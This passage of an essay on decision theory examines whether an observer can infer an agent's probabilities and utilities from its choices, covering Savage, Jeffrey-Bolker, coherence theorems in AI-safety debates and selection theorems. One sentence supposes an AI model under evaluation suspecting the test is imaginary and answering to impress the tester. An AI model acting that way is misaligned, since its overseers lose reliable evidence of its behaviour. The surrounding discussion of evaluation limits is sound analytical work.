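To do this, the observer must see which shot the archer chooses at many different stakes, and must assume that a dollar after a hit is worth the same to the archer however carefully he shot. The agent must also have some influence over the event. The method therefore doesn't work for Mr. Smith, who isn't performing the operation, or for elections and the weather, which most people can't affect.

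#### Choices after new information

In 2019 the economist Jay Lu proposed using choices that people make after they receive information. Suppose Dana takes a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if she will get sick and 20% of the time if she won't. The result alone doesn't separate the two explanations of her choices, because it multiplies her odds of sickness by the same factor in both. But the explanations imply different rates of positive results. If her probability of sickness is 0.75, she should expect a positive result 65% of the time, and if it is 0.5, only 50% of the time. An observer who watches many such choices can see how often people like Dana act as if the test had been positive, without seeing any results.

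In this example, the observer must know how accurate the test is and assume that Dana's beliefs match the real frequencies. If people like her fall sick half the time but she believes they do so three quarters of the time, half the tests will come out positive, and the observer will attribute to her a belief of 0.5 that she doesn't hold. The assumption that her beliefs match the frequencies is a form of rational expectations, and it takes for granted part of what we wanted to find out about her beliefs.

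#### Betting on something the agent has no stake in

Tsakas looks for a second question that is connected to the first but that the agent doesn't care about in itself. In his example, a woman thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. He is eligible for a drug trial in which he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She knows the odds, but not which he will get. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug or the placebo.

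Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery to 30%. The observer first offers her bets that pay only if he recovers. One pays $100 if he recovers and had the placebo. Another pays $100 if he recovers and a lottery with known odds comes up. She is indifferent between the two when the lottery has a 25% chance of coming up. Money may be worth a great deal to her if he recovers, but this affects both bets equally, so her indifference shows that, if he recovered, she would think it 25% likely that he had the placebo. Similar bets that pay only if he remains paralysed show that, in that case, she would think it 56.25% likely.

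Her two answers have to average out to the 50% she started with. If $r$ is her overall probability that he recovers while in the trial, then

$$0.25\,r + 0.5625\,(1-r) = 0.5,$$

and $r = 0.2$. The probability that he recovers and had the placebo is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. We divide this by the 0.5 probability of getting the placebo, and the result is the 10% we were looking for.

If no trial is available, the observer could tell her that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. The calculation is the same. Either way, she has to believe the observer and revise her beliefs correctly, though Tsakas thinks the method could adjust for systematic errors in how people revise them. She also mustn't care about the drug or the doctor for any other reason. If the drug had serious side effects, for example,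 she would care which treatment he had received.

Tsakas acknowledges that this method, like Savage's, involves an assumption that no choice can test. Its advantage is that the observer can choose the second question to suit the case. It is much easier to believe that a woman doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she values money equally whether or not he can walk. But to judge this, the observer must already know quite a lot about how she thinks the pill, the illness and her own life are connected.

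### Jeffrey's theory

Most of these difficulties arise because Savage separates states, which have probabilities, from outcomes, which have utilities. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) removes this distinction by giving both a probability and a desirability to every proposition the agent can consider, except contradictions. A proposition's desirability is how good the agent would expect things to be if it were true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) gives the example of a swim with friends. How much I want to swim depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on how likely I am to drown. We can always divide a proposition further in this way, so no final outcome has a value independent of beliefs.

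If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the desirability of "$A$ or $B$" is an average weighted by their probabilities:

$$D(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,D(A) + P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

The agent ranks propositions, so it doesn't have to imagine a coin toss controlling the weather or rank acts that would be impossible in some states. "My wife dies and I have $50" is an ordinary proposition with its own desirability, so state-dependent utility needs no special treatment.

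The ranking still contains some information about probabilities. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally desirable and $C$ is better than both. If the agent is indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", then $A$ and $B$ must be equally probable. If $A$ were more probable, "$A$ or $C$" would have a lower average desirability than "$B$ or $C$". But this test only works for equally desirable propositions. Savage could compare the probabilities of any two events by attaching the same prize to each, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow.

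#### How far the probabilities can change

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out the consequences. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, discusses when a ranking has a probability and a desirability that fit it, and how far they are unique. As Broome states the result, a second pair $P'$ and $D'$ fits the same ranking exactly when there are numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ such that

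$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\bigl(c\,D(A)+d\bigr), \qquad D'(A) = \frac{a\,D(A)+b}{c\,D(A)+d}$$

for every proposition $A$. These numbers must meet three conditions. First, $ad-bc$ must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order. Second, $c\,D(T)+d$ must equal 1, where $T$ is a proposition that is certain to be true. This makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Third, $c\,D(A)+d$ must be positive for every $A$, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. If $c$ is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero point and unit of desirability change.

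For example, let $G$ and $B$ be two equally likely propositions, exactly one of which is true, with desirabilities 1 and −1. Assume nothing in the ranking is better than $G$ or worse than $B$. With $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.5$ and $d=1$, the probability of $G$ becomes $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ and its desirability becomes $1/1.5 = 2/3$. The probability of $B$ becomes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and its desirability becomes $-1/0.5 = -2$.

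| | Original probability | Original desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| $B$ | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| $G$ or $B$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Probability times desirability is still 0.5 for $G$ and −0.5 for $B$. The agent may be someone who thinks the good and bad results are equally likely, or an optimist for whom the bad result would be much worse. Both would rank all propositions in the same order.

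Still, beliefs and desirabilities can't be exchanged as freely here as they could for Dana, whose choices would fit any positive probabilities as long as her utilities changed to match. Once we fix the zero point and unit of desirability, only the number $c$ can vary. Each proposition's probability changes by a factor that depends on how desirable the proposition is. Equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities, and a proposition exactly as desirable as $T$ keeps its probability.

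#### Rotating the picture

Demski presents the transformation geometrically in *Probability is real and value is complex*, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Vladimir Nesov made a similar observation in 2009. We draw each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability and whose vertical component is its probability times its desirability. To combine two propositions that can't both be true, we add their arrows. The steeper an arrow, the more desirable the proposition. Rotating all the arrows together changes the propositions' probabilities and desirabilities, but preserves the arrows' order of steepness as long as none passes the vertical.

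Demski's example shows that this can affect more than the probabilities of states. A traveller has to take the left or the right path in one of two possible worlds. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city (desirability 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the second, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). The traveller is unsure which path they will take and considers all four combinations of world and path equally likely. Going left has an average desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so they go left.

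After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left is still better. But the probability of the golden-city world has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.25 given that the traveller goes left, and risen to about 0.69 given that they go right. On this description, the traveller thinks the path they take is evidence about which world they are in. So an observer who used it would be wrong about how the traveller thinks their actions relate to the world, as well as about how much they want to reach the city.

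One reader of Demski's post objected that a traveller who considers the worlds equally likely whichever path they take has definite beliefs that the rotation fails to respect. The objection is a good one, and in this example it settles the matter. If the path and the world have to be independent, the four new probabilities must satisfy

$$(1+c)(1+0.5c) = (1-c)(1-0.5c),$$

and this holds only if $c=0$. A single fact about the traveller's world-model would therefore fix all their probabilities. But the observer has to get this fact from somewhere other than the traveller's ranking, because the ranking is equally compatible with a traveller who believes that the path is evidence.

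#### When the probabilities become unique

One way to make the probabilities unique is to assume that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. In the example of $G$ and $B$, if desirabilities run only from −1 to 1, $c$ can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability of $G$ can be anything between 0 and 1. If we add more extreme propositions, so that desirabilities run from −10 to 10, $c$ has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, since otherwise some probability would become zero or negative. The probability of $G$ is then between 0.45 and 0.55. With no limit in either direction, $c$ must be 0.

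This gives an observer little to work with. Broome points out that it is unclear what is special about a ranking whose desirabilities have no limits. Such a ranking has no best or worst proposition, but neither do some rankings with limited desirabilities. Having no limit in only one direction isn't enough, because a suitable transformation can always turn such a scale into a limited one. An observer also sees only finitely many choices, so there could always be a limit beyond the most extreme option seen so far.

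Another way is to treat comparisons of likelihood as separate evidence. If we know that the agent considers $G$ and $B$ equally likely, then $c$ must be 0, since any other value makes one of them more probable. More generally, *Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2020) cites a 1964 result by Villegas that two probability functions on an infinite set of propositions are identical if they rank the propositions in the same order. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, combines a ranking of likelihoods with a ranking of preferences to get a unique probability function and desirabilities that are unique except for zero point and unit. He sees no loss in using both rankings, because he thinks it was a mistake to try to reduce rational belief to rational desire.

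Richard Bradley instead has the agent also rank conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, I stay at home". This also gives a unique probability, and the agent only has to state preferences. Joyce's method requires the observer to learn which of two things the agent thinks more likely. The observer can't infer this from bets without knowing what the prizes are worth to the agent in each state, so in practice the observer usually has to ask.

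### Whether the convention does any harm

Some decision theorists think none of this is a real problem. In their view, which Tsakas describes but rejects, assuming that utility is the same in every state is a convention, like choosing a zero point. The resulting probabilities may not be the agent's real beliefs, but they predict choices between acts just as well. Baccelli describes other proposals, which drop separate probabilities and record only the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state. This is enough to predict much of the behaviour economists care about.

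Finance offers some support for this view. A commenter on Demski's post notes that analysts price financial contracts every day with "risk-neutral" probabilities, which differ from how likely they think the events are. If a contract that pays $100 in a recession costs $30, then, ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability of a recession is 0.3. Everyone in the market may think the actual probability is 0.2 but pay extra because money is more useful in a recession. This difference causes no trouble as long as nobody treats the 0.3 as a forecast.

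Mrs. Smith, however, wants a forecast. Suppose she will have the operation only if her chance of survival is above 60%. Her husband thinks it is 50%, but the decision theorist reports two thirds, so she has the operation. The reported number would predict her husband's bets perfectly, but that doesn't help her. Tsakas gives similar examples, such as an investor who wants to know how a property expert expects house prices to change, or a researcher who wants to know whether supporters of two parties really disagree about who will win an election. If supporters value money more when their own side wins, they will bet on that side more readily, and the researcher may mistake this for wishful thinking.

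If Mr. Smith's wife asks him what he believes and he sincerely answers "fifty-fifty", it would be strange to tell her that two thirds describes his opinion equally well. This is a reason to doubt that his beliefs are nothing more than whatever fits his choices.

The convention can also lead to wrong predictions about choices when something changes a person's beliefs directly. Suppose a doctor convinces Dana that her chance of being sick next month is 50%. If she previously thought it was 75% and values money equally in both states, she will now be indifferent between $100 if sick and $100 if well. If she already thought it was 50% but needs money more when sick, the doctor has told her nothing new, and she will still want $300 if well in place of $100 if sick. An insurer who wrongly assumed the first explanation would expect her to want less cover after talking to the doctor, but she would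 want the same amount.

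## Coherence theorems and the question of what the utility is about

Savage and Jeffrey asked which beliefs and utilities would fit an agent's preferences. Writers on AI often start with whether the agent wastes anything, which is easier to see. They argue that an agent that never gives up something it wants without getting anything in return must act as if it had a utility function and probabilities, and they call the supporting results coherence theorems. An observer who could infer both the utilities and the probabilities would learn a lot about how safe a machine is. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) imagines a delivery drone whose goal is harmless but which sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

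The best-known version of the argument is in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice and pay a penny to have pineapple instead. They then accept a free swap to onion and another back to mushroom, which leaves them with the original slice and a penny poorer. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because another one (keeping the first slice) would have been better in one respect and worse in none. Anyone who ranks the three toppings in a consistent order avoids it.

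The same idea can yield amounts as well as rankings. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he buys a $1 million liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could swap the transplant for the machine, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. If no such swap is possible, his choices fit a fixed price per life, at least for options that are small compared with his budget. An observer can infer this price only roughly. If the administrator accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices.

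Yudkowsky uses the prices of bets to derive the rules of probability. Let's apply the essay's numbers to the umbrella. Someone is willing to buy or sell three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1 if it wins:

| Ticket | Price |
|---|---|
| It rains | 60 cents |
| The umbrella leaks, with a refund if it stays dry | 70 cents |
| It rains and the umbrella leaks | 20 cents |

If we sell them ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third, they lose $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the umbrella leaks. To avoid a certain loss, they would have to price the third ticket at $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ dollars. So prices that nobody can exploit follow the rules of probability, which makes them look like the person's beliefs about rain and umbrellas.

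John Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, compares this to inferring the market's probabilities for a future share price from the prices of options on the share. The comparison also shows a weakness of the method, because option prices give only risk-neutral probabilities. Dana wastes nothing under either explanation of her choices, so we can't infer from the absence of waste how likely she thinks she is to be sick.

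In a footnote, Yudkowsky calls these examples "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than proofs, and he refers readers to harder results, above all the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. He concludes only that if we can't see a powerful machine wasting anything, we should by default expect it to look to us, at least approximately, as if it had probabilities and a utility function.

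### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this expectation rules out no behaviour. Any policy maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 to anything else it could have done. For example, a robot that twitches forever maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. An observer who knows only that an agent maximises some utility function therefore knows nothing about what it will do.

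In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo traces the problem to what we count as an outcome. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. The traveller has wasted $150 if the outcomes are cities. But if the outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may prefer making the round trip, and no choice could count as a mistake.

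Ngo has two objections to requiring that outcomes be states of the world at a single moment. First, some sensible goals are not about any single moment. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world would show whether they had succeeded. Second, the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. We ignore such differences because they rarely matter to people, but no axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about the pattern of static on a television. Ngo concludes that we should give up on formal coherence as a way of predicting real behaviour.

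Savage used the same freedom to describe outcomes in more detail when he answered the bathing-suit objection, so that a reasonable person no longer looked inconsistent. But if we can add detail without limit, we can make any agent look consistent, including the twitching robot. To set a limit, we need to know which differences the agent notices and cares about, and an observer who has only the agent's behaviour doesn't know this.

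Some defenders accept the objection but think it matters less than it seems. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that every object maximises some utility function, but holds that this description is worth using only for some objects. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents which waste things they care about will face pressure to change, because they may reform themselves, their designers may fix them, or competitors may displace them. This is plausible, and gives us a reason to expect less waste over time. But the pressure acts only on an agent that already cares about something it can waste, and we still have to find out what that is.

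### A theorem about final states

Wentworth replies to Shah that the theorems were always about utility over something specific, which we choose before asking whether the agent's behaviour fits. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) proves a small result of this kind.

Suppose a robot can move between three rooms, A, B and C. At each step it can go to any room or stay where it is, and nothing happens by chance. Utility depends only on which room it ends in. Suppose also that its policy is always to stay put. If it starts in A, it stays there when it could have gone to B or C, so the policy is optimal only if A is at least as good as the others. The same reasoning applies to B and C. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three rooms are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

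The general proof works backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the best final value the agent can still reach from state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where the maximum runs over the states $s'$ that the agent can get to in one step. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can reach both $x$ and $y$ from two different states, and goes to $x$ from one of them and to $y$ from the other. The first choice requires $V(x) \ge V(y)$ and the second requires $V(y) \ge V(x)$, so $x$ and $y$ are equally good. The final states to which the policy leads from $x$ and from $y$ must then be equally good too.

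If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same utility. Otherwise we can sort the final states into groups of equals and number the groups from worst to best according to the agent's choices, and the policy is optimal for those values. An observer then learns a partial ranking of the final states. The agent never faces a risk, so the observer can't tell from its choices how much better one final state is than another.

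This result depends on the assumption that only the final outcome matters. If the robot also gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it doesn't move, staying put is optimal. More generally, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding its action at each step enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but in empty space only certain fields are possible. Similarly, coherence limits what an agent does only when it acts now for the sake of something far off.

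I think this answers Shah's objection for an observer who already has reason to believe that the agent cares about final states. But the observer can't get that reason from the agent's choices. A robot that stays put may be indifferent between the rooms or may like staying still, and the theorem applies only once we have ruled out the second explanation.

A commenter on the theorem showed that we must also decide which final states count as the same. Imagine a building where the front door and the side door both lead to two prize rooms, A and B. If only the room matters, a policy that picks room A from the front and room B from the side can't be optimal unless the rooms are equally good. But if the final state includes a record of the route, and the agent values having walked straight ahead, this policy may be optimal. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, noted that when every route from a single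 starting point leads to a different final state, each route is the best way to reach its own final state.

Byrnes considers this mostly a technicality, because in practice different routes do lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who cares only about what a ledger will show in 2050 could do as they please for 25 years and then alter the ledger. A third commenter replied that the world never returns to the same state, but any map of it does. If so, whether two routes end in the same place depends on the map, and we need the agent's map rather than our own to interpret its choices.

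The theorem takes that map for granted. Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. Adding some chance to the robot's movements would be easy. But if the robot didn't know which state it was in, the proof would fail, because its choices could no longer depend on the state alone. The theorem derives only the agent's values, and Wentworth and Lorell would like to derive its probabilities too. The theorem can also mislead an observer when the agent's map is wrong. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that all the doors are locked. It will stay put wherever it is, even if it thinks room A is far better than the others. An observer who applied the theorem would conclude that the robot is indifferent between the rooms.

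### The world-model of a bacterium

In 2021 Wentworth complained that economists and AI researchers pay too little attention to what utilities are about. The theorems they cite yield utilities only for outcomes the agent can bet on, but these researchers then assign utilities to entire states or histories of the world, which the agent often can't observe, let alone bet on.

Edouard Harris replied that we can still treat such an agent as choosing between lotteries over those outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem takes this approach, deriving utilities from choices between lotteries with given odds. Wentworth answered that someone then has to supply the odds, which are not necessarily the agent's probabilities. To show why this matters, Wentworth asked what world-model and utility function an *E. coli* bacterium has. It seems reasonable that a bacterium looking for food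 resembles a utility maximiser in some way that a rock does not. But we can choose the states and outcomes so that the description fits trivially, and Wentworth wants a version of the claim that could turn out to be false.

Suppose we place the bacterium in a channel where going left leads to sugar with probability 0.7 and going right with probability 0.3. It goes left, and we describe it as maximising expected sugar, but the probabilities in that description are ours. Anscombe and Aumann could assume that people believe the odds of a roulette wheel, but we can't assume that a bacterium believes our odds, because we have no way to tell it what they are.

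The experiment also doesn't show that the bacterium values sugar. Suppose it swims just as readily towards a chemical that resembles food but can't feed it. We could say that it values food and mistakes the chemical for food, or that it values the chemical for its own sake. These explanations give it different world-models and utilities, but predict the same swimming. With a person, we could explain the difference between the chemical and food and see whether their behaviour changed. If we can't teach the bacterium that difference, further bets of the same kind won't help us choose between the explanations.

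Wentworth calls the existing coherence theorems "pretty weak" but still thinks such theorems are the right kind of tool, because a theorist can use them to derive probabilities from the trade-offs an agent accepts instead of assuming the probabilities.

### Finding something that works like money

To interpret a trade-off, an observer has to know what the agent is giving up, and Wentworth has elsewhere called this the main problem. The pizza argument works because of the penny. Money adds up across decisions, and other things being equal it is better to have more of it, so Wentworth calls it a "measuring stick of utility". In a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics, we have no general way to recognise what serves as money. To find it by looking for what the agents want more of, we would first have to know which things in the simulation are agents and what they want.

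Energy is an obvious candidate, since almost any goal takes some. If a bacterium burns energy to get from one place to another, perhaps it prefers the second place. But resources don't always work as a measure. One participant in these debates imagines teenagers in a play stock market who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers. They will throw away any amount of play money, so an observer who measured their preferences by it would get nonsense. Another participant replied that such players soon run out of money and leave the market to the rest. This is true of a market, but the observer would then learn only about the players who remain.

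Even with a perfect measuring stick, we would still need to know the agent's world-model. Someone who pays a dollar to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy normally prefers anchovy, but if they misread the menu and think they are ordering onion, the dollar measures how much they want onion. Spending shows what an agent prefers only if we know what it thinks it is buying. I doubt that recognising resources is the main problem on its own, because an observer who solved it would still not know which outcomes the bacterium distinguishes.

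### Selection theorems

Wentworth proposes studying the process that produced an agent as well as the agent's choices. *Selection Theorems* (2021) describes a research programme on the kinds of agent that evolution, machine learning or economic competition tend to produce. Its questions include whether these agents have world-models, what form their goals take, and how both relate to the physical system. Each theorem takes some of this as given and derives the rest. A coherence theorem takes the bets as given and derives a utility function and probabilities.

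The Kelly criterion, a rule for betting, shows how knowledge of the selection process could help an observer. Among gamblers who repeatedly bet part of their wealth, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth do best in the long run. Suppose such a gambler stakes a fraction $f$ of their wealth at even odds and thinks they will win with probability $p$. They choose $f$ to maximise

$$p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

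and the best choice is $f = 2p-1$. An observer who sees a long-term survivor stake 20% of their wealth can infer that $p$ is 0.6. The observer did not have to get the utility function from the gambler's choices, because competition had already removed most gamblers who bet differently.

This inference only works where we know what the competition rewards. It also doesn't show that the gambler believes anything. If the true chance of winning is 0.6, someone who stakes 20% out of habit does as well as someone who stakes it because they believe the chance is 0.6. We can infer which belief would justify the bet, and with a bacterium it may be hard to say what else there is to know about its beliefs.

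*Selection Theorems* acknowledges the shortcomings of existing results. In the comments, Wentworth says that coherence theorems fail for real agents, especially humans, because the theorems' hidden assumptions are too strong. One is that the agent has no internal state that affects its choices. Without this assumption, an agent may behave more like a committee whose members have different utility functions than like a single maximiser. A later reviewer valued the programme but had seen little research on it in the following couple of years.

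### Agents that waste nothing without maximising utility

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of the cited theorems shows what writers on AI had claimed, that an agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker connect utilities to axioms about preferences, and don't concern dominated strategies. The betting arguments constrain beliefs but not preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

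Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's example of an incomplete preference is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even if we add a dollar to the egg. They can't be indifferent between the original two, because then the added dollar would make them prefer the egg.

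Such a person seems easy to exploit, because they might swap the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to swap back. Each swap is acceptable to them, but they end up with the same egg and a dollar less. Thornley replies that they can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg, they won't pay to get it back. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades on offer, this rule protects them from every such trap and never makes them act against a preference.

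Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist on a more natural reading of the term, and gave a short proof that an unexploitable agent has no circular preferences. Shah also thought it unfair to criticise an informal description of a theorem for leaving out an assumption, and said people had already discussed the gap over completeness. Thornley answered that ruling out circular preferences is much weaker than showing that an agent maximises expected utility. By the end they largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

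A more substantial reply is to argue for the axioms directly. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses sequences of trades like these to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality, and finds the case for a fourth axiom, continuity, weaker. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if Thornley's rule defeats the argument for completeness, they are in doubt too.

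The behaviour in Allais's example violates independence, an axiom related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Yudkowsky describes how this could cost someone money. Suppose they prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a 90% chance of five million, but prefer the gamble on five million if a coin toss will first decide whether they play. We set a switch to "one million" and announce such a toss. They pay a penny to move the switch to "five million". If the toss then lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back.

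Someone who makes a plan before the toss and keeps to it pays only once and gets what they paid for. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, found that the versions of the axiom strong enough to support expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions than the weakest version. By contrast, Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*, argue that agents who especially like or dislike unknown odds can be exploited under very general conditions.

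I find Thornley's case convincing as far as it goes. An agent can avoid waste without maximising expected utility, so an observer can't assume that a capable agent maximises it.

### What an observer can still infer

This objection doesn't affect the representation theorems, because they don't depend on the argument about waste. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the observer can still derive probabilities and utilities from them, subject to the earlier qualifications. But the observer has to check that the preferences satisfy the axioms, rather than assume they do because the agent is intelligent.

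If the agent has incomplete preferences, its choices can be misleading. Suppose one person starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then follows Thornley's rule and refuses the egg with a fee. A second person with the same preferences starts with the album and accepts the egg with a fee. An observer who knows that their preferences are the same and assumes that each choice reveals a utility will write

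$$u(\text{album}) \ge u(\text{egg}) > u(\text{egg with fee}) \ge u(\text{album}),$$

which is impossible. The observer could restore consistency by counting "the egg with a fee, after giving up the egg" as a separate outcome. But unlimited freedom to include the past in outcomes is what made every policy a maximiser in Shah's construction. It would be better to allow for a set of utilities and probabilities, as Nau does for agents who have ranked only some acts, and to treat a single choice as weak evidence of a preference.

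Such checks are easier to run on machines that can read than on bacteria. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes tests for AI models based on representation theorems. One test checks whether the model's probability judgements would expose it to a guaranteed loss. Another gives the model a series of budgets and checks whether any utility function fits its purchases. A third has it choose investments that pay different amounts in different states, and checks whether any combination of beliefs and risk aversion fits its choices.

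A model that passes the third test behaves, within the test, like a maximiser of expected utility. But the tester supplied the states and payoffs, so the result depends on the model understanding them as the tester does. If it suspects that the investments are imaginary and that its real task is to impress the tester, its consistent choices may reveal what it thinks a sensible investor would do.

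## Deriving the agent's states and causal beliefs from its choices

Savage's method and the investment test for AI models both require the observer to know the agent's states. Several theorists have tried to drop this requirement by having the observer infer the states too. The observer starts with a set of sentences, menus or variables and sees how the agent ranks the options built from them.

### Options as small programs

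Blume and colleagues point out that real options, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "leave the money in the bank", aren't described in terms of states. Their theory starts from a list of basic actions and a list of tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. An option is a small program built from these, such as "if the broker recommends shares, buy shares, else buy bonds". The agent ranks these programs, and the observer assumes nothing about states or outcomes.

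Suppose the only test is whether the broker recommends shares, and the only actions are buying shares and buying bonds. An investor called Omar then has four different programs to rank:

| Program | Broker recommends shares | Broker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares | shares | shares |
| Follow the broker | shares | bonds |
| Defy the broker | bonds | shares |
| Buy bonds | bonds | bonds |

Savage's sure-thing principle applies to acts defined on states, which the observer doesn't have yet. Blume and colleagues replace it with an axiom called cancellation. For example, one list might contain "buy shares" and "buy bonds", and another "follow" and "defy". Whether or not the broker recommends shares, each list produces one purchase of shares and one of bonds. The axiom applies when two lists match in this way and each program in the first is paired with one in the second. If the agent likes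 the first list's program at least as much as its partner in every pair but one, it must like the second list's program at least as much as its partner in the remaining pair. So if Omar likes "buy shares" at least as much as "follow", he must like "defy" at least as much as "buy bonds". This is reasonable because both comparisons depend only on whether he would rather have shares or bonds when the broker doesn't recommend shares.

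The cancellation axiom applies to matching lists of any length, which makes it stronger than it looks. Blume and colleagues construct an acyclic ranking that obeys a close relative of the sure-thing principle but violates cancellation once each list contains three options.

By their theorem, a ranking satisfies cancellation exactly when it is a ranking by expected utility for some set of states, set of outcomes, probability and utility. If the agent can compare all the programs, the states can be the $2^n$ possible combinations of answers to the $n$ tests. If the agent can't compare some of them, the theorem gives a set of probabilities or utilities instead of a single one.

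Deriving the states from the person's choices has an advantage for experiments. Normally a researcher turns a written question into a table of states and outcomes and checks the answers against Savage's axioms. If the answers violate the axioms, the person may be inconsistent, or may have had a different table in mind. Cancellation, by contrast, can fail only because of how the person ranks the programs. Two people can also trade stocks when they have no states in common, for example if one studies price-earnings ratios and the other astrological tables.

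#### Surgery and radiation again

Blume and colleagues' theory naturally explains why more people in the lung cancer experiment chose radiation when they saw the figures stated as deaths. It treats "Ninety of 100 surgery patients live through the treatment" and "ten of 100 die during it" as two separate tests. Whether the tests are connected depends on the statements the agent takes for granted, which Blume and colleagues call the agent's theory.

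If the two statements are equivalent in the agent's theory, the agent has to make the same choice under both wordings. If they aren't, the list of states includes some in which 90 patients live and it is false that ten die. Someone can then choose surgery after reading one version and radiation after reading the other, and still maximise expected utility. Blume and colleagues mention a similar case in which people offered to pay more for insurance covering hospital stays due to "any disease or accident" than for insurance covering them for any reason.

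An observer can therefore learn from a person's choices which facts they fail to connect. But some people may see that the two sets of figures are equivalent and still find the word "die" more frightening. An observer who leaves the equivalence out of the theory will wrongly describe them as having missed it. To distinguish them from people who did miss it, the observer would have to ask people whether the figures agree.

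#### What happens to probability and utility

Suppose Omar's ranking is the order in the table, from "buy shares" at the top to "buy bonds" at the bottom. In the simplest explanation, shares lead to a good outcome and bonds to a bad one, whatever the broker thinks. Following the broker then gets Omar the good outcome if the broker recommends shares, and defying the broker gets it otherwise. Since Omar prefers to follow, his probability that the broker will recommend shares must be above one half. Any such probability fits his ranking, and so do any two utilities that are higher for the good outcome than for the bad one. Blume and colleagues use this example to show how far their theorem is from Savage's uniqueness result. Omar ranks only four programs, whereas Savage's agent ranks infinitely many acts.

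Even the conclusion that the probability is above one half depends on the choice of outcomes. The theorem lets the observer construct the outcomes too, so "shares after a recommendation" and "shares without one" can be different outcomes with different utilities. Let bonds be worth 0 in both cases. Then both of these explanations fit Omar's ranking:

| Probability of a recommendation | Utility of shares after one | Utility of shares without one |
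|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1.25 |

In both rows, probability times utility is 2 if the broker recommends shares and 1 if not. The four programs therefore have expected utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

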